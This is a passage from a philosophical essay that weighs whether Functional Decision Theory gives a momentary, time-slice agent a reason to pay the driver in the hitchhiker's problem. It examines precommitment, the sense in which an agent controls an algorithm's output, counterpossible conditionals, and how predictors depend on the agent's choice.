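| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

A follower of updateful FDT accepts that if her output had been different, the prediction would have been different too, so she takes one box when box B is opaque. But once she sees that the box is full, she conditions on that fact and takes both. She would keep her money in the city by the same reasoning. A commenter on DiGiovanni's post described much the same theory as "time-slice FDT" and suggested that certainty about the box's contents "supersedes" subjunctive dependence. So a momentary agent can accept the first four premises and still refuse to pay the driver.

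MacDermott and colleagues point out that selecting a policy while still conditioning on your observations won't have the desired effect. For the traveller in the city, the policy of paying still costs $1,000, while refusing costs nothing. DiGiovanni objects that a policy of taking one box makes the most money only from the point of view of someone who doesn't yet know what is in the boxes, so appealing to it assumes updatelessness. The fifth premise therefore needs its own support.

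Updateless CDT raises the opposite problem. Its followers take one box in the transparent problem without using any logical arrows, and MacDermott and colleagues conclude that FDT takes one box there because of its updatelessness rather than its notion of dependence. Subjunctive dependence therefore seems unnecessary in the hitchhiker's case.

Subjunctive dependence does matter if the agent is momentary. In updateless CDT, the agent supposes that her decision rule is physically different and that this causes a different prediction, so the rule must have been in place before the predictor acted. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could learn the effect of such a change by assigning decision rules to agents at random and recording how they fare. But the traveller in the city cannot cause herself to have had a different rule in the desert, so updateless CDT evaluates a change she can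 no longer make. In FDT, she sets the output she is producing now, and the driver's judgement is supposed to depend on that output. The defence needs this dependence to connect her present choice with the rescue, and it needs the prior to keep the connection relevant once she knows she is safe.

The "prior" in the fifth premise is the probability distribution P in FDT's formula, an input the traveller has now, alongside her observation x. She can be certain that she is safe and still use P to rank the outputs. This makes the premise synchronic. If "prior" meant the beliefs she had in the desert, the premise would give authority to her past attitudes, which a defender of momentary agents cannot allow. But time-slice rationality gives her no reason to accept even the synchronic premise. Hedden wants to replace conditionalization, the rule that new beliefs should be your old ones revised on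 new evidence, with a norm for what to believe given your current evidence. The traveller's current evidence includes the city around her, so she needs a reason from outside Hedden's view to weigh her options by probabilities that leave the city out.

### The argument from precommitment

Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same conclusion by a separate and much shorter argument, which they call the argument from precommitment. Its principle is that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is also rational to behave, predictably, as though one had. They add that real precommitments take foresight and planning and can cost money, whereas a follower of FDT gets the same benefits without precommitting.

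MacDermott and colleagues calculate that a follower of CDT or EDT can expect $11,000 from the transparent problem. If she could bind herself to take one box if she saw that it was full, while staying free to take the $1,000 if it was empty, she could expect $990,010. Someone who has never bound herself, but acts as she would have wished to be bound, can expect the same amount.

These figures make acting as if bound look attractive, but the principle derives what is rational for the traveller in the city from what was rational for her in the desert. Doody's test for an irreducibly diachronic requirement is whether someone can break it without breaking any synchronic one. If CDT is the correct synchronic norm, a traveller who would gladly have bound herself in the desert but keeps her money in the city has chosen correctly at both times and still broken the principle. If some other synchronic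 norm already requires her to pay, she doesn't need the principle. Either way, the principle cannot give a momentary agent her reason to act as if committed.

Rewording the principle as "Do what you now believe you would have bound yourself to do" does not help much. This version satisfies Hedden's Synchronicity because it mentions only present beliefs. But the driver might have liked to bind the hitchhiker to pay $5,000, and nobody thinks this gives her a reason to pay that much. If her own earlier wish counts and his does not, it can only be because the wish was hers, and Impartiality rules that out.

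Doody offers a synchronic reason for following through. He argues that people care about the stories others could tell about how they behave over time, so choosing what is best by their present concerns can look like obeying a diachronic norm. This may well explain why many real travellers would pay, but it gives no reason to pay to a traveller who cares only about her life and her money.

Yudkowsky and Soares also put the argument from precommitment another way. They say that the correct decision theory should endorse its own use. CDT fails this test because it recommends that its followers stop using it in future dilemmas but keep using it in any they are already in. Some defenders of CDT, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this result and hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, but a defender of momentary agents should side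 with Burgess and Joyce, since she too denies that what is best at one time must fit with what is best at another. She can use FDT's account of dependence, but not this argument for it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the argument little weight on its own, and say that it is persuasive because followers of FDT end up with more utility.

Some descriptions of updateless theories make the link between an agent's earlier and later selves part of the theory. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied quotes a summary of UDT by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in which the agent does "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do". (LessWrong is the website where Dai proposed UDT.) Schmied suggests taking this literally, so that a person should resolve, as soon as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have bound herself to do. If the resolution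 takes hold, she pays the driver out of something like loyalty to her past self, even though she thinks that paying is irrational. Schmied says that this gives the same practical recommendations as FDT with fewer strange claims. However, it works only if the person has actually made the resolution. Schmied's hitchhiker is relieved to have made it before going into the desert, and a hitchhiker who hadn't would have no such reason to pay.

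The six-premise argument does not involve a resolution or an earlier self. Commitment appears only in its conclusion, as a description of what the agent does. The description fits because the calculation for paying matches the calculation for binding herself in advance. If the traveller could have bound herself in the desert at no cost, doing so would have raised her prospects from −$990,000 to −$10,990 by causing the driver to believe her. Supposing that her procedure outputs "pay" gives the same two figures, because the driver responds to the output just as he would have responded to the binding.

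The match fails when the earlier decision depended on the binding itself. Imagine a second driver who cannot judge character and takes only passengers who sign an enforceable contract to pay him $1,000. The traveller signs, which is plainly rational, and on arrival discovers that a clerical error has made the contract void. On the principle that an agent should act as though bound whenever binding herself was rational, she should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this result with the word "predictably", since nobody predicted what she would do without a contract. The six-premise argument gives her no reason to pay either, because the driver's decision depended on her signature and not on what her procedure would output if she were free to choose.

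## Whether an agent controls what its algorithm outputs

In the six-premise argument, the traveller at the cash machine chooses an output of her decision algorithm, and the driver's earlier judgement depends on that output. Defenders of FDT often say that she "controls" the output, but whether they are right depends on what they mean by control.

### Causing, settling and being depended on

In the most familiar sense, to control something is to cause it. When the traveller presses the buttons on the cash machine, she causes $1,000 to leave her account. Defenders of FDT do not claim that she has this kind of control over the driver's earlier judgement.

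People also control things by settling them. While the traveller is deliberating, whether she will pay is an open question for her, and she settles it by making up her mind. She doesn't have to find out what she will do by studying herself, the way the driver studied her.

Finally, something can have control in the sense that other things depend on it. A sum in this sense controls what appears on the screen of any calculator working it out, though nobody thinks the sum makes choices.

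The argument requires that the traveller can settle, by making up her mind, the output on which the driver's judgement depended. She does not need causal control over that judgement. But if it merely depended on a function, she would have no more control over it than a calculator has over arithmetic. Settling only her own conduct would give her just the control that followers of CDT already allow her.

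### Choosing what was always true

In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) describes a twin prisoner's dilemma in which an agent seems to have this kind of control. The agent is an AI system that wants money only for itself and is deterministic, so the same inputs always lead to the same behaviour. The authorities make a perfect copy of it and put the two in identical rooms a great distance apart. Each can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself.

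Each room has a whiteboard, and whatever one system writes on its board, the other writes too. They would fail to make the boards differ even if someone offered them ten million dollars to do it. Carlsmith concludes that each system, for all practical purposes, controls what the other does, and that it would be crazy to take the $1,000.

Carlsmith then extends the claim to the past. Suppose the copying takes place on Monday and the choice on Friday. The system's state on Monday and its program already determine what it will do on Friday. A traditional argument against free will starts from facts like these. Only one choice is compatible with the past and the laws of nature, so anyone free to choose differently would have to be free to choose the past or the laws, and nobody is. Carlsmith accepts compatibilism, the view that people can be free even if earlier conditions determine everything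 they do. He therefore reverses the argument and concludes that, since the agent is free to choose, it must in some sense be free to choose the past or the laws.

The agent's choice on Friday does not change Monday's state. If the agent cooperates on Friday, then Monday's state was always one that would lead to cooperation, and anyone who had kept a sealed copy since Monday could run it and check. Carlsmith suggests that we can change the past about as much as we can change the future in a deterministic world, which is "not at all, and enough to matter for practical purposes".

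One reader commented that "control" is a misleading word for correlation, because some earlier event causes both choices. This complaint about the word is fair, since the matching runs both ways, and Carlsmith himself says that each system is as much the other's puppet as its puppeteer. But the example shows that an agent in this position should not reason as if the two choices could differ. Followers of FDT can explain this by saying that both systems are answering the same question and that each settles the answer. Followers of EDT can say that cooperating is excellent evidence about the copy. Carlsmith thinks his points about determinism fit well with EDT, so the example is much better evidence against CDT than it is for control of an algorithm.

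He also observes that the feeling of control is strongest when the copy would match any whim, and weaker when it would match only some choices, although he would still cooperate in that case. In the hitchhiker case, the driver has at most foreseen the traveller's answer to one question, and he would not match her whims.

In *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, Soares replies to Carlsmith that a predictor of this limited kind does not respond to the whole person. In his analogy, you use a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331 and bet on the answer. Soares later uses another calculator to find out whether 1331 is prime, which involves checking whether 7 divides it. It would be odd to say that his longer calculation caused your bet. Soares sees himself as a longer calculation that contains a simple decision algorithm, and he says that the algorithm, not he, controlled the prediction.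 When Carlsmith asked whether Soares controls the algorithm's output, Soares answered that "the algorithm controls the output of me".

This seems to leave the traveller with nothing to settle. However, Soares grants that the algorithm is part of him. He also accepts that "her algorithm" and "her" mean almost the same thing for someone who is still torn over Newcomb's problem and is drawing on her whole personality to decide. A defender of momentary agents can go further, because she considers a person only at the moment of choice, with the beliefs, aims and options that person has then. On her view, the person's deciding just is the running of the algorithm on those beliefs and aims, and there is no further self outside it. So if the person settles anything by deciding, it is the algorithm's output.

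The phrase "possible outputs" in the second premise is still a problem. Soares says he cannot make his decision theory choose two boxes, because he cannot make two boxes the better choice. Likewise, if the traveller's algorithm is a fixed function, she cannot make it give any output other than the one it gives for its current input. The other outputs are possible only in the sense that she can suppose them or has not yet ruled them out.

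### The parity argument

Yudkowsky and Soares expect critics to say that followers of FDT are deluded, since they act as though they could control mathematical functions and events in their own past. They reply that followers of CDT have the same problem. In a deterministic world, a person can perform only one act, yet a follower of CDT imagines performing several and picks the one with the best results. A follower of FDT likewise imagines a function giving several outputs for the same input, though it can give only one. Any principled objection to controlling the type (the output wherever it occurs) would therefore apply equally to controlling the token (the agent's own act now). They conclude that the problem of control cannot decide between the theories.

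This is a good reply to anyone who thinks deliberation is pointless if only one output was ever possible, since it would then be pointless for everyone in a deterministic world. But determinism and mathematics rule out other outputs in different ways. Suppose the past and the laws of nature together lead the traveller to pay. A world in which she keeps the money is still consistent, because either the past or the laws could have been a little different. Now suppose her decision algorithm is a fixed function that gives "pay" for her present input. As Yudkowsky and Soares accept, there is no consistent world in which the same function gives "refuse" for that input. A critic therefore has a principled objection to the claim that she controls the type, because supposing a different output contradicts mathematics, but this objection doesn't apply to the token.

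Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that followers of CDT imagine something impossible, namely that the agent's physical act changes while her decision function behaves as before. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed their paper for a journal, disputes this in his blog post *On Functional Decision Theory*. When he considers taking one box, he imagines his decision function outputting "one box". He is entitled to do so, because it is a contingent matter which function a person's brain computes. That brain might have developed differently or misfired, and neither possibility conflicts with mathematics.

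### Two bets on the laws of nature

A follower of CDT still has to say which consistent scenario she is imagining. The philosophers Arif Ahmed and Adam Elga have turned this into an argument against CDT. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* sets out their argument to answer it.

An agent is almost certain that a particular set of deterministic laws, D, is true. She can raise her hand or keep it down, and she faces two bets:

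- In the first bet, she wins a prize for raising her hand if D is true, and the same prize for keeping it down if D is false. Elga thinks she should clearly raise it.
- In the second bet, H is a statement about the distant past. It says that conditions then were such that, if D is true, she will raise her hand now. She gets $1,000,000 if H is true, and an extra $1,000 for keeping her hand down whether or not H is true. She can't affect the distant past, so a follower of CDT keeps her hand down, just as she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

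Elga proves that these two answers are inconsistent. Say the agent is 99% confident in D whichever act she supposes. If D is true, H must be true if she raises her hand and false if she keeps it down. So H is at least 99% likely supposing she raises her hand, and at most 1% likely supposing she doesn't. In the second bet, raising her hand is then worth at least $990,000 and keeping it down is worth at most $11,000.

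The proof does not depend on these numbers. Let p be the probability that D is true if she raises her hand, and q the probability that D is false if she keeps it down. Raising it is right in the first bet only if p is greater than q. The probability of H is at least p if she raises her hand and at most q if she doesn't. H is therefore more likely if she raises it, so she should raise it in the second bet too if the prize is large enough and the bonus small enough.

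If a follower of CDT holds the past fixed when she supposes each act, she has to suppose that the laws might fail, and she loses her reason for betting on them. If she lets the past vary with her act, she is treating her choice as making a difference to the past. If she holds both the past and the laws fixed, some of the scenarios she considers are contradictory. Elga's proof rules this out by giving such scenarios a probability of zero.

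Fusco replies on behalf of CDT that the agent need not assign the same probabilities in both bets. The bets have different prizes, and learning what is at stake can change what an agent expects to do, and therefore what she believes about anything her act is evidence about. Fusco models this on the story of a man who knows that Death has an appointment with him in either Damascus or Aleppo, almost certainly in whichever city he goes to. The more he expects to go to Aleppo, the more reason he has to go to Damascus. If probabilities can shift in this way, Elga's proof does not show that CDT is inconsistent. But within each bet the agent must still decide whether the past or the laws would have been different if she had acted otherwise.

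In another blog post, Schwarz mentions a different way out, based on the philosopher Cian Dorr's argument that in a deterministic world, if you acted differently, the past would have been different. A version of CDT that uses such counterfactuals gives the answers Ahmed prefers. This is not enough for followers of FDT, who need the driver's judgement in particular to vary with the traveller's choice. If she refused, the past would have been different, but his judgement could still have been the same. A small change in her nerve cells, too slight for him to notice, might have been enough to make her refuse.

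Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that followers of CDT have a problem with determinism too. Anyone who supposes a different act in a deterministic world must also suppose that something about the laws or the past was different. But a follower of FDT has to suppose that a mathematical truth is false, and it is much harder to say what would follow from that.

### Counterpossibles

On the standard account, associated with the philosopher David Lewis, you evaluate "If A were true, C would be true" by looking at the possible worlds most like ours in which A is true. The conditional is true if C is true in all of them. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the conditional is trivially true, whatever C is.

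This would make the traveller's calculation arbitrary. Suppose her procedure in fact outputs "pay". It is then trivially true that if it had output "refuse", the driver would have left her in the desert. It is also trivially true that he would have brought her to the city and she would have kept her $1,000. Her calculation gives refusing a value of −$990,000, but on this account she could equally well have given it any other value.

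Schwarz reaches a similar result from mathematical practice. To show that there is no largest prime number, mathematicians suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. They accept whatever follows from the supposition, however absurd. If followers of FDT suppose outputs in this way, he says, the theory is "doomed", because anything at all follows from a mathematical falsehood. He has two further worries:

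- The supposition may leave the agent with incoherent probabilities. She presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic while she supposes that her function has a different output. But the axioms entail that it doesn't, so she is certain of some claims and also of something that contradicts them. Yudkowsky and Soares borrow a theorem from the philosopher James Joyce, which connects rational preferences with maximising expected utility, and the theorem assumes that supposing something leaves the probabilities coherent.
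- It is unclear how much else should change. If the agent supposes that FDT gives a different output in one problem, can she hold fixed what it outputs in others? If she can't, she may end up choosing an act because of the advantages of some different act in an unrelated problem.

The graph provides part of the answer to Schwarz. A follower of FDT changes only what the arrows lead to, rather than deriving all the logical consequences of a false statement, so her other outputs stay fixed unless an arrow connects them. Her probabilities for the variables in the graph can be perfectly coherent, and incoherence appears only if she adds arithmetic to the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares say they think of hypotheticals as tools for evaluating acts, like notes on scratch paper, and not as beliefs or descriptions of possible worlds. This keeps the calculation from collapsing, but only because the arrows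 already encode an answer to the disputed question of what would be different if the output were different.

Yudkowsky and Soares mainly reply that people already reason well about mathematical claims that may be impossible. Mathematicians can work out what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. Followers of FDT need only enough of this skill to say how a prediction would change if their output were different. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that there is no satisfactory theory of such reasoning, but they consider this problem technical rather than philosophical.

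The example shows less than they need. A mathematician can explore what follows if the conjecture is false because, for all she knows, it is false. Similarly, someone who hasn't multiplied 678 by 987 can say that if the answer is 669,168, both calculators will show 669,168. Her uncertainty is enough to support a conditional about what is the case if something else is. But conditional probabilities already capture such conditionals, and EDT uses conditional probabilities. FDT is supposed to differ from EDT partly because its followers can evaluate an output even when they are certain they will not give it.

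The traveller herself has little uncertainty about what her procedure outputs. She could promise honestly only because she knew in the desert that she would pay, so she already knows the output when she reaches the city. Perhaps she can still treat both answers as possible while she deliberates, but then she has to set aside what she knows about her procedure as well as her knowledge that she is safe.

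A better defence is that some conditionals with impossible "if" clauses seem true and others false. It seems true that if 6288 + 1048 were 3159, two working calculators would both show 3159, and false that one of them would show 12. Yudkowsky and Soares cite work by Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno, who argue that such conditionals are not all trivially true. If they are right, the standard account is mistaken and the traveller's conditionals may have real content. She would still need a way to tell which mathematical facts to keep and which to give up, and nobody has provided a general one.

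Schwarz also asks why the supposition has to be impossible. The traveller could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who refuses in this situation, which is a contingent claim. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar idea, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They reject it because the predictor predicts the function she actually uses. For the prediction to match her choice, she would have to imagine predictors treating her actual function as though it behaved like another one, which raises the original problem again.

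Their objection works well for two agents who arrived at the same function independently, since one could have been different without the other being different. It works less well for the driver, who was studying the traveller herself. If she had been a refuser, he would have been studying a refuser, and no mathematical truth would have had to be different. But this supposes that she was already a different kind of person in the desert, so she needs a reason to think that her decision in the city settles what kind of person she was then. Carlsmith's claim about choosing the past might supply one, but she would then be exercising control through her own past, and the defence would no longer depend on supposing that a fixed function has a different output.

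### Comparing options without claiming control

Schwarz recommends that Yudkowsky and Soares stop making claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently. If you are looking at an empty box, it is natural to say that you would get nothing if you took only that box. He allows that when a predictor is very reliable, people may also understand this sentence as allowing them to reason back to what the predictor must have done. But he thinks FDT should not rest on such readings, and that an agent should instead evaluate an act by supposing that FDT outputs it, which differs from supposing that she performs it.

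The hitchhiker's problem shows how evaluating an algorithm's output differs from evaluating an act. Almost all of the disvalue that the traveller assigns to the output "refuse" comes from scenarios in which she dies in the desert and so never refuses anyone.

Soares does not accept the separation. In his exchange with Carlsmith, he says that if the traveller didn't pay, she would have died in the desert. Carlsmith imagines an opponent who finds this "flat out metaphysically wrong" and who thinks a false claim about what happens if she doesn't pay is worse than a strange claim about what is rational. Soares agrees that this is a legitimate objection, but he makes the same charge against followers of CDT, saying that they imagine contradictions to be relevantly possible when they picture the traveller cheating a driver who has judged her correctly.

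Carlsmith suggests that she could refuse and thereby make the driver's judgement of her wrong. Soares replies that her algorithm does not control the driver's accuracy. Carlsmith is holding the driver's favourable judgement fixed, so that refusing makes him wrong, while Soares is holding his accuracy fixed, so that refusing makes his judgement unfavourable. The meaning of "control" does not settle which of the two to hold fixed.

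Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that an agent who wants as much utility as possible should imagine her procedure giving different outputs and choose the output that goes with the best imagined world. They say in their conclusion that FDT does not commit anyone to a view about free will or about what an agent "really" can do. On this account, the second premise gives a list of outputs to consider and the fourth gives a rule for ranking them. The traveller can follow the rule at the cash machine using only her present beliefs, aims and options, without believing that she has any power over the past.

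But she also loses the reason to pay that talk of control seemed to give her. If her decision settled what the driver thought, she would be paying for her rescue. If paying only scores highest under a certain rule, she can ask why she should use that rule when another lets her keep $1,000. Carlsmith cares less than most philosophers about this sort of question. When he imagines facing the boxes in Newcomb's problem, he feels he is deciding what to do rather than asking which choice is rational, and he is content to say that two-boxing is rational in one sense and one-boxing in another. The traveller could take the same attitude and pay. Someone who wants to show that rationality requires her to pay can't take that attitude and has to defend the rule in some other way, most obviously by how well its followers do.

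## When an earlier prediction computes the same function

Whatever the justification for FDT's way of ranking outputs, the theory favours paying the driver only if his judgement depended on the output the traveller is now choosing. The third premise, that an accurate earlier prediction of her choice computed that same output, is meant to establish this dependence. But a prediction can be accurate for reasons that have nothing to do with how she decides.

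### Four drivers

Suppose four drivers pass through the desert, and each is right about 99% of the travellers he meets. They differ only in their methods.

| How the driver predicts | What would differ if her output were "refuse" instead of "pay" |
|---|---|
| Runs an exact simulation of her in the city | The simulation would refuse |
| Proves a theorem about what her decision procedure does in the city | He would have proved that she refuses |
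| Judges her character from a short conversation | He might have noticed something |
| Looks up how often people from her home town pay | Nothing |

The simulation is the clearest case of dependence. Topper (2020) explains in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* that a deterministic decision algorithm must give the same result when it meets an identical problem at another time or place. The problems only have to match in their relevant features. The driver must therefore simulate her as she will be later, safe in the city with the cash machine in front of her, because a simulation of her pleading for a lift would compute something else. If the algorithm tells two copies to toss a coin, they can act differently because each tosses its own.

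An exact simulation may also give her a reason to pay that doesn't involve subjunctive dependence. Some commenters on the essay *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) point out that the person deciding may not know whether she is the original or the simulation. If she is the simulated traveller, her paying causes the driver to rescue the real one. At even odds, paying gives her a 50% chance of saving a life worth $1,000,000 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000, so a follower of CDT could pay too. This reasoning works only if she cares about the real traveller even when she is the simulation, and one commenter notes that a selfish person might not.

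The driver with the theorem works from a description of her procedure and proves, without running it, that it outputs "pay" when she reaches the city. If his reasoning is sound, he could not have proved this unless it were true, so his forecast depends on her output. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar predictor for Newcomb's problem. It has an accurate representation of the agent's decision function, which they liken to a twin inside the predictor's mind, but it does not carry out the function. Such cases fit their broad test for dependence better than their definition, which requires two systems to compute the same function.

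They are also harder to handle formally. Abram Demski, a defender of updateless theories, says in a comment on MacAskill's essay that simple mathematical versions of FDT succeed against a strong predictor but fail in "Agent Simulates Predictor" problems. In these problems, the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction before choosing, and then treats it as fixed.

Most human predictors resemble the driver who judges character. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without ending it, but we can't infer from the predictor's accuracy how much dependence remains. If 99% of travellers pay, a driver who gives everyone a lift is right 99% of the time, but he would have taken this traveller whatever her output was.

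The better choice depends on how much the forecast would differ if her output were different. In Newcomb's problem, suppose that box B has a chance b of being full if her output is "take both boxes", and b + d if it is "take one box". Taking one box gains her d × $1,000,000 on average and costs her $1,000, so it is better whenever d is above 0.1%.

Topper tested how accurate a predictor needs to be by simulating a population in which agents who earned more left more copies of themselves. The agents faced the transparent Newcomb problem with random prizes and a predictor whose accuracy was between 50% and 100%. In three of the first six runs, followers of FDT soon dominated the population, and the least accurate predictor in those three runs was right 68.9% of the time. But Topper's program gives the predictor a set chance of knowing what the agent will choose, so all of its accuracy above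 chance comes from dependence. We can't assume the same about a human judge of character.

### Predicting from statistics

MacAskill argues that most predictors would not run or represent the agent's algorithm. A predictor might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, or know how the agent has acted in the past. It might also paint the transparent box green because green is her favourite colour and she will struggle to leave it behind. On the most natural reading, an agent who follows FDT treats all of these as mere correlations and takes both boxes. A predictor only has to beat chance to create a Newcomb problem, so she would take both boxes in most of them. MacAskill thinks FDT then loses much of its appeal, because the intuition in favour of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

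Demski accepts that FDT may recommend two boxes in such cases. He distinguishes evidential Newcomb problems, in which the choice is evidence about the prediction, from functional ones, in which the prediction depends on the agent's output. The transparent version is functional but not evidential, so it would not be surprising if some problems were evidential but not functional. Other commenters argue that taking both boxes is plainly right against a predictor who goes by nationality. An Englishwoman who takes one box leaves with nothing, because her choice doesn't change her nationality. If she knows the predictor's method, even a follower of EDT should take both, because her choice gives her no evidence about the box beyond what she already has from her nationality.

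This reply is convincing, because within each group, Scots and English, people who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than people who take one. But it means that the third premise is false as it stands. Accuracy is not enough, so the premise has to be limited to predictions that would have been different if the output had been different. A traveller whose driver relied on her home town's record has no reason under FDT to pay him.

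MacAskill's other two examples are less clear. A record of her choices in earlier Newcomb problems may well reflect the procedure she is using now, but a record of her shopping probably does not. The predictor with the green paint relies on a weakness that may bypass her reasoning.

Even a statistic about a nation may involve a little dependence. Demski imagines that 10% of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that helps to explain how they choose. If one of them had chosen differently, the rest of the 10% might have too. He suggests that this may not be enough to change the forecast, but by the calculation above, a 0.1% chance of changing it from "both boxes" to "one box" would make one box the better choice. A follower of FDT who counts such weak dependence will therefore take one box in many cases where FDT's defenders expect her to take both.

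### A small change in the predictor

MacAskill also objects that there is no sharp line between a statistical regularity and a prediction. He imagines a physical process, S, that, like the smoking lesion, tends both to make people take one box and to result in money in box B. A follower of FDT takes both boxes, since S does not depend on her output. Now suppose that S affects the box through another agent, who looks at S, sees that it will make her take one box, and puts the money in. MacAskill presumes that a follower of FDT would now take one box, and he finds it arbitrary that adding an agent should matter so much. We could also make the agent less and less sophisticated, or make S itself more and more like a predictor. At some point a tiny physical change would reverse what FDT recommends.

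One commenter, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported Yudkowsky and Soares's work, rejects the presumption. The commenter argues that if S is a fact about the decision-maker's body that her decision does not affect, she should take both boxes whether or not anyone looks at S. That seems right, since anyone who inspects S is doing no more than a doctor who reads a scan. Yudkowsky and Soares invite the misunderstanding by contrasting "predictor-like things" with "lesion-like things", which suggests that the predictor's intelligence is what matters.

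Cases are difficult when S is part of how she decides. A predictor who scans her brain also observes a physical process that causes her choice, but that process carries out her decision procedure, while the lesion only gives her a craving that the procedure takes into account. A trait such as impulsiveness falls somewhere between the two, and FDT as it stands does not specify where to put it on the graph.

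Demski and several other commenters reply that sudden reversals are normal in any theory on which people should choose the best option. If two hotels charge almost the same price, a change of one cent can change which one you should book. Demski adds that a follower of CDT who is unsure about the causal structure of her situation will also switch choices at some precise level of doubt.

This is a good answer if dependence comes in degrees, because the advantage of taking one box shrinks to zero as d falls to 0.1%, the point where the advice changes. If dependence is all or nothing, however, a tiny change in the predictor could take her from a case where two boxes are better by $1,000 to a case where one box is better by $979,000, which does not happen with hotel prices. Yudkowsky and Soares speak of weaker and stronger dependence, which suggests degrees, but they do not explain how to measure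 it.

### Whether there is a fact about the algorithm

The third premise also requires a fact about whether two systems compute the same function. MacAskill denies that there is one. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. If the sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign, so the two calculators run different algorithms. If people in the foreign country use the sign to mark positive numbers, the calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks no deeper fact makes one of these descriptions correct. If he is right, whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm depends on how someone chooses to interpret the symbols, and FDT gives no definite advice even when the predictor simulates her.

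One commenter replies that the two calculators are clearly isomorphic, meaning that you can translate every step of one into a step of the other. It does not matter if the agent outputs "one box" and the simulation outputs "une boîte". The agent can compare the two matching pairs of outputs and pick the better pair. The predictor's behaviour also helps fix the translation, because "une boîte" is the output that leads it to fill the box.

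MacAskill raises another worry that translation does not remove. On most accounts of physical computation, a system runs an algorithm if its physical states can be suitably mapped to the algorithm's states, and there are usually many such mappings. Some process in the US economy might happen to match FDT's algorithm. To suppose that the algorithm had a different output, the agent would then have to suppose that the economy was different too, though the economy is clearly irrelevant to her choice.

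Demski agrees that a successful account must rule this out, and he calls the general problem a big challenge for FDT. He makes two points in its defence:

- He thinks we need facts about which computations are running anyway, because whether an organism is suffering seems to depend on what its brain computes. This will persuade only people who already hold a computational view of the mind.
- He suggests that claims about what depends on a computation could be subjective, as many people think prior probabilities are. A momentary agent could accept this, since her graph is already part of what she believes. But it conflicts with Hedden's defence of momentary agents, which assumes that one body of evidence never permits two rational opinions.

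A natural restriction is that a system computes a function only if it would also have given the right outputs for other inputs. A chance match in the economy would fail as soon as the input changed, while a good simulation of the traveller would still match her if the fare were $5,000. The restriction works well for simulations but helps less with the driver who judges character, because his impression of her may match her reasoning on only one question.

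### When the person has changed

A decision function gives one output for each input, but an agent rarely gets the same input twice. By Tuesday she has seen things she had not seen on Monday, and her probabilities and values (P in FDT's formula) may have changed too. Her choices on the two days are therefore usually outputs for different inputs, so the choices need not match.

A prediction made on Monday can depend on Tuesday's choice if the predictor computes the same function as the agent, using the inputs the agent will have on Tuesday. Similarly, you can work out 678 × 987 today even if nobody will ask you for the answer until tomorrow.

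In the hitchhiker's problem, the driver judges the traveller's honesty in the desert. He does not compute her later choice himself, so his judgement is linked to what she does in the city only through her own forecast of it. Suppose her forecast is right only some of the time, she always promises to pay, and the driver is still 99% accurate about whether she means it.

| How often her forecast is right | Chance of a ride if she will pay | Chance of a ride if she will refuse | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
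|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 1% | −$10,990 | −$990,000 |
| 90% | 89.2% | 10.8% | −$108,892 | −$892,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | −$500,500 | −$500,000 |

Because so much is at stake, paying is better as long as she predicts her own choice correctly more than about 50.03% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance.

An unexpected change in the traveller is a bigger problem. Suppose she has a religious conversion during the drive and now wants to give all her money to the poor. Yudkowsky and Soares model something similar in their treatment of the smoking lesion, where the agent may have either of two sets of preferences. They give each set its own decision function, and when the agent supposes a different output for one, the other's output stays the same. In the desert, the traveller predicted her choice by asking what someone with her old values would do. In the city, her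 new values give her a different decision function, and the driver's judgement did not depend on that function. If she supposes that she refuses to pay, she keeps the $1,000 and is still rescued, so a follower of FDT refuses.

If she had bound herself in the desert, she would still have to pay after her conversion. The argument's conclusion, that she should act as she would have committed herself to act, therefore fails for someone who has changed in a way nobody foresaw. It can hold if the change was foreseeable, as with Hedden's young nobleman, who knows he will be a rightist by middle age. Someone predicting what he will do at sixty could take that into account.

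The same reasoning applies if her decision theory has changed. Suppose a follower of CDT expects to refuse to pay, the driver rescues her by mistake, and she comes to accept FDT on the way to the city. Her new way of deciding played no part in his judgement, so FDT gives her no reason to pay.

These results fit the idea that rationality concerns a momentary agent. Her reason to pay depends on whether the forecast used the inputs she has now, not on whether she is the same person who made the promise.

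Read strictly, though, the formula makes dependence too fragile. Any change in P gives a different function, even if she has only come to like a song she heard on the car radio. Topper's rule that only relevant features have to match avoids this, but the traveller may be unsure which features are relevant. Suppose she thinks there is a chance s that the driver's judgement depended on the output she is now choosing, and that otherwise he was 99% likely to take her whatever she chose. She should pay $1,000 if s is above about 0.1%. If the fare were $500,000, s would have to be above about 50.5%. Doubts about whether she has changed therefore matter little unless the fare is large compared with the value of the rescue.

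### Going to the gym

In the gym example, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on dependence between one person's choices on different days. Getting fit is worth $1,000,000 and skipping a session is worth $1,000. A follower of FDT goes to the gym because she expects to make the same choice in future as she makes today.

Suppose she needs 36 sessions. The first brings her nothing unless she keeps going, while the last brings her $1,000,000 immediately, so a procedure could easily output "skip" on the first day and "go" on the last.

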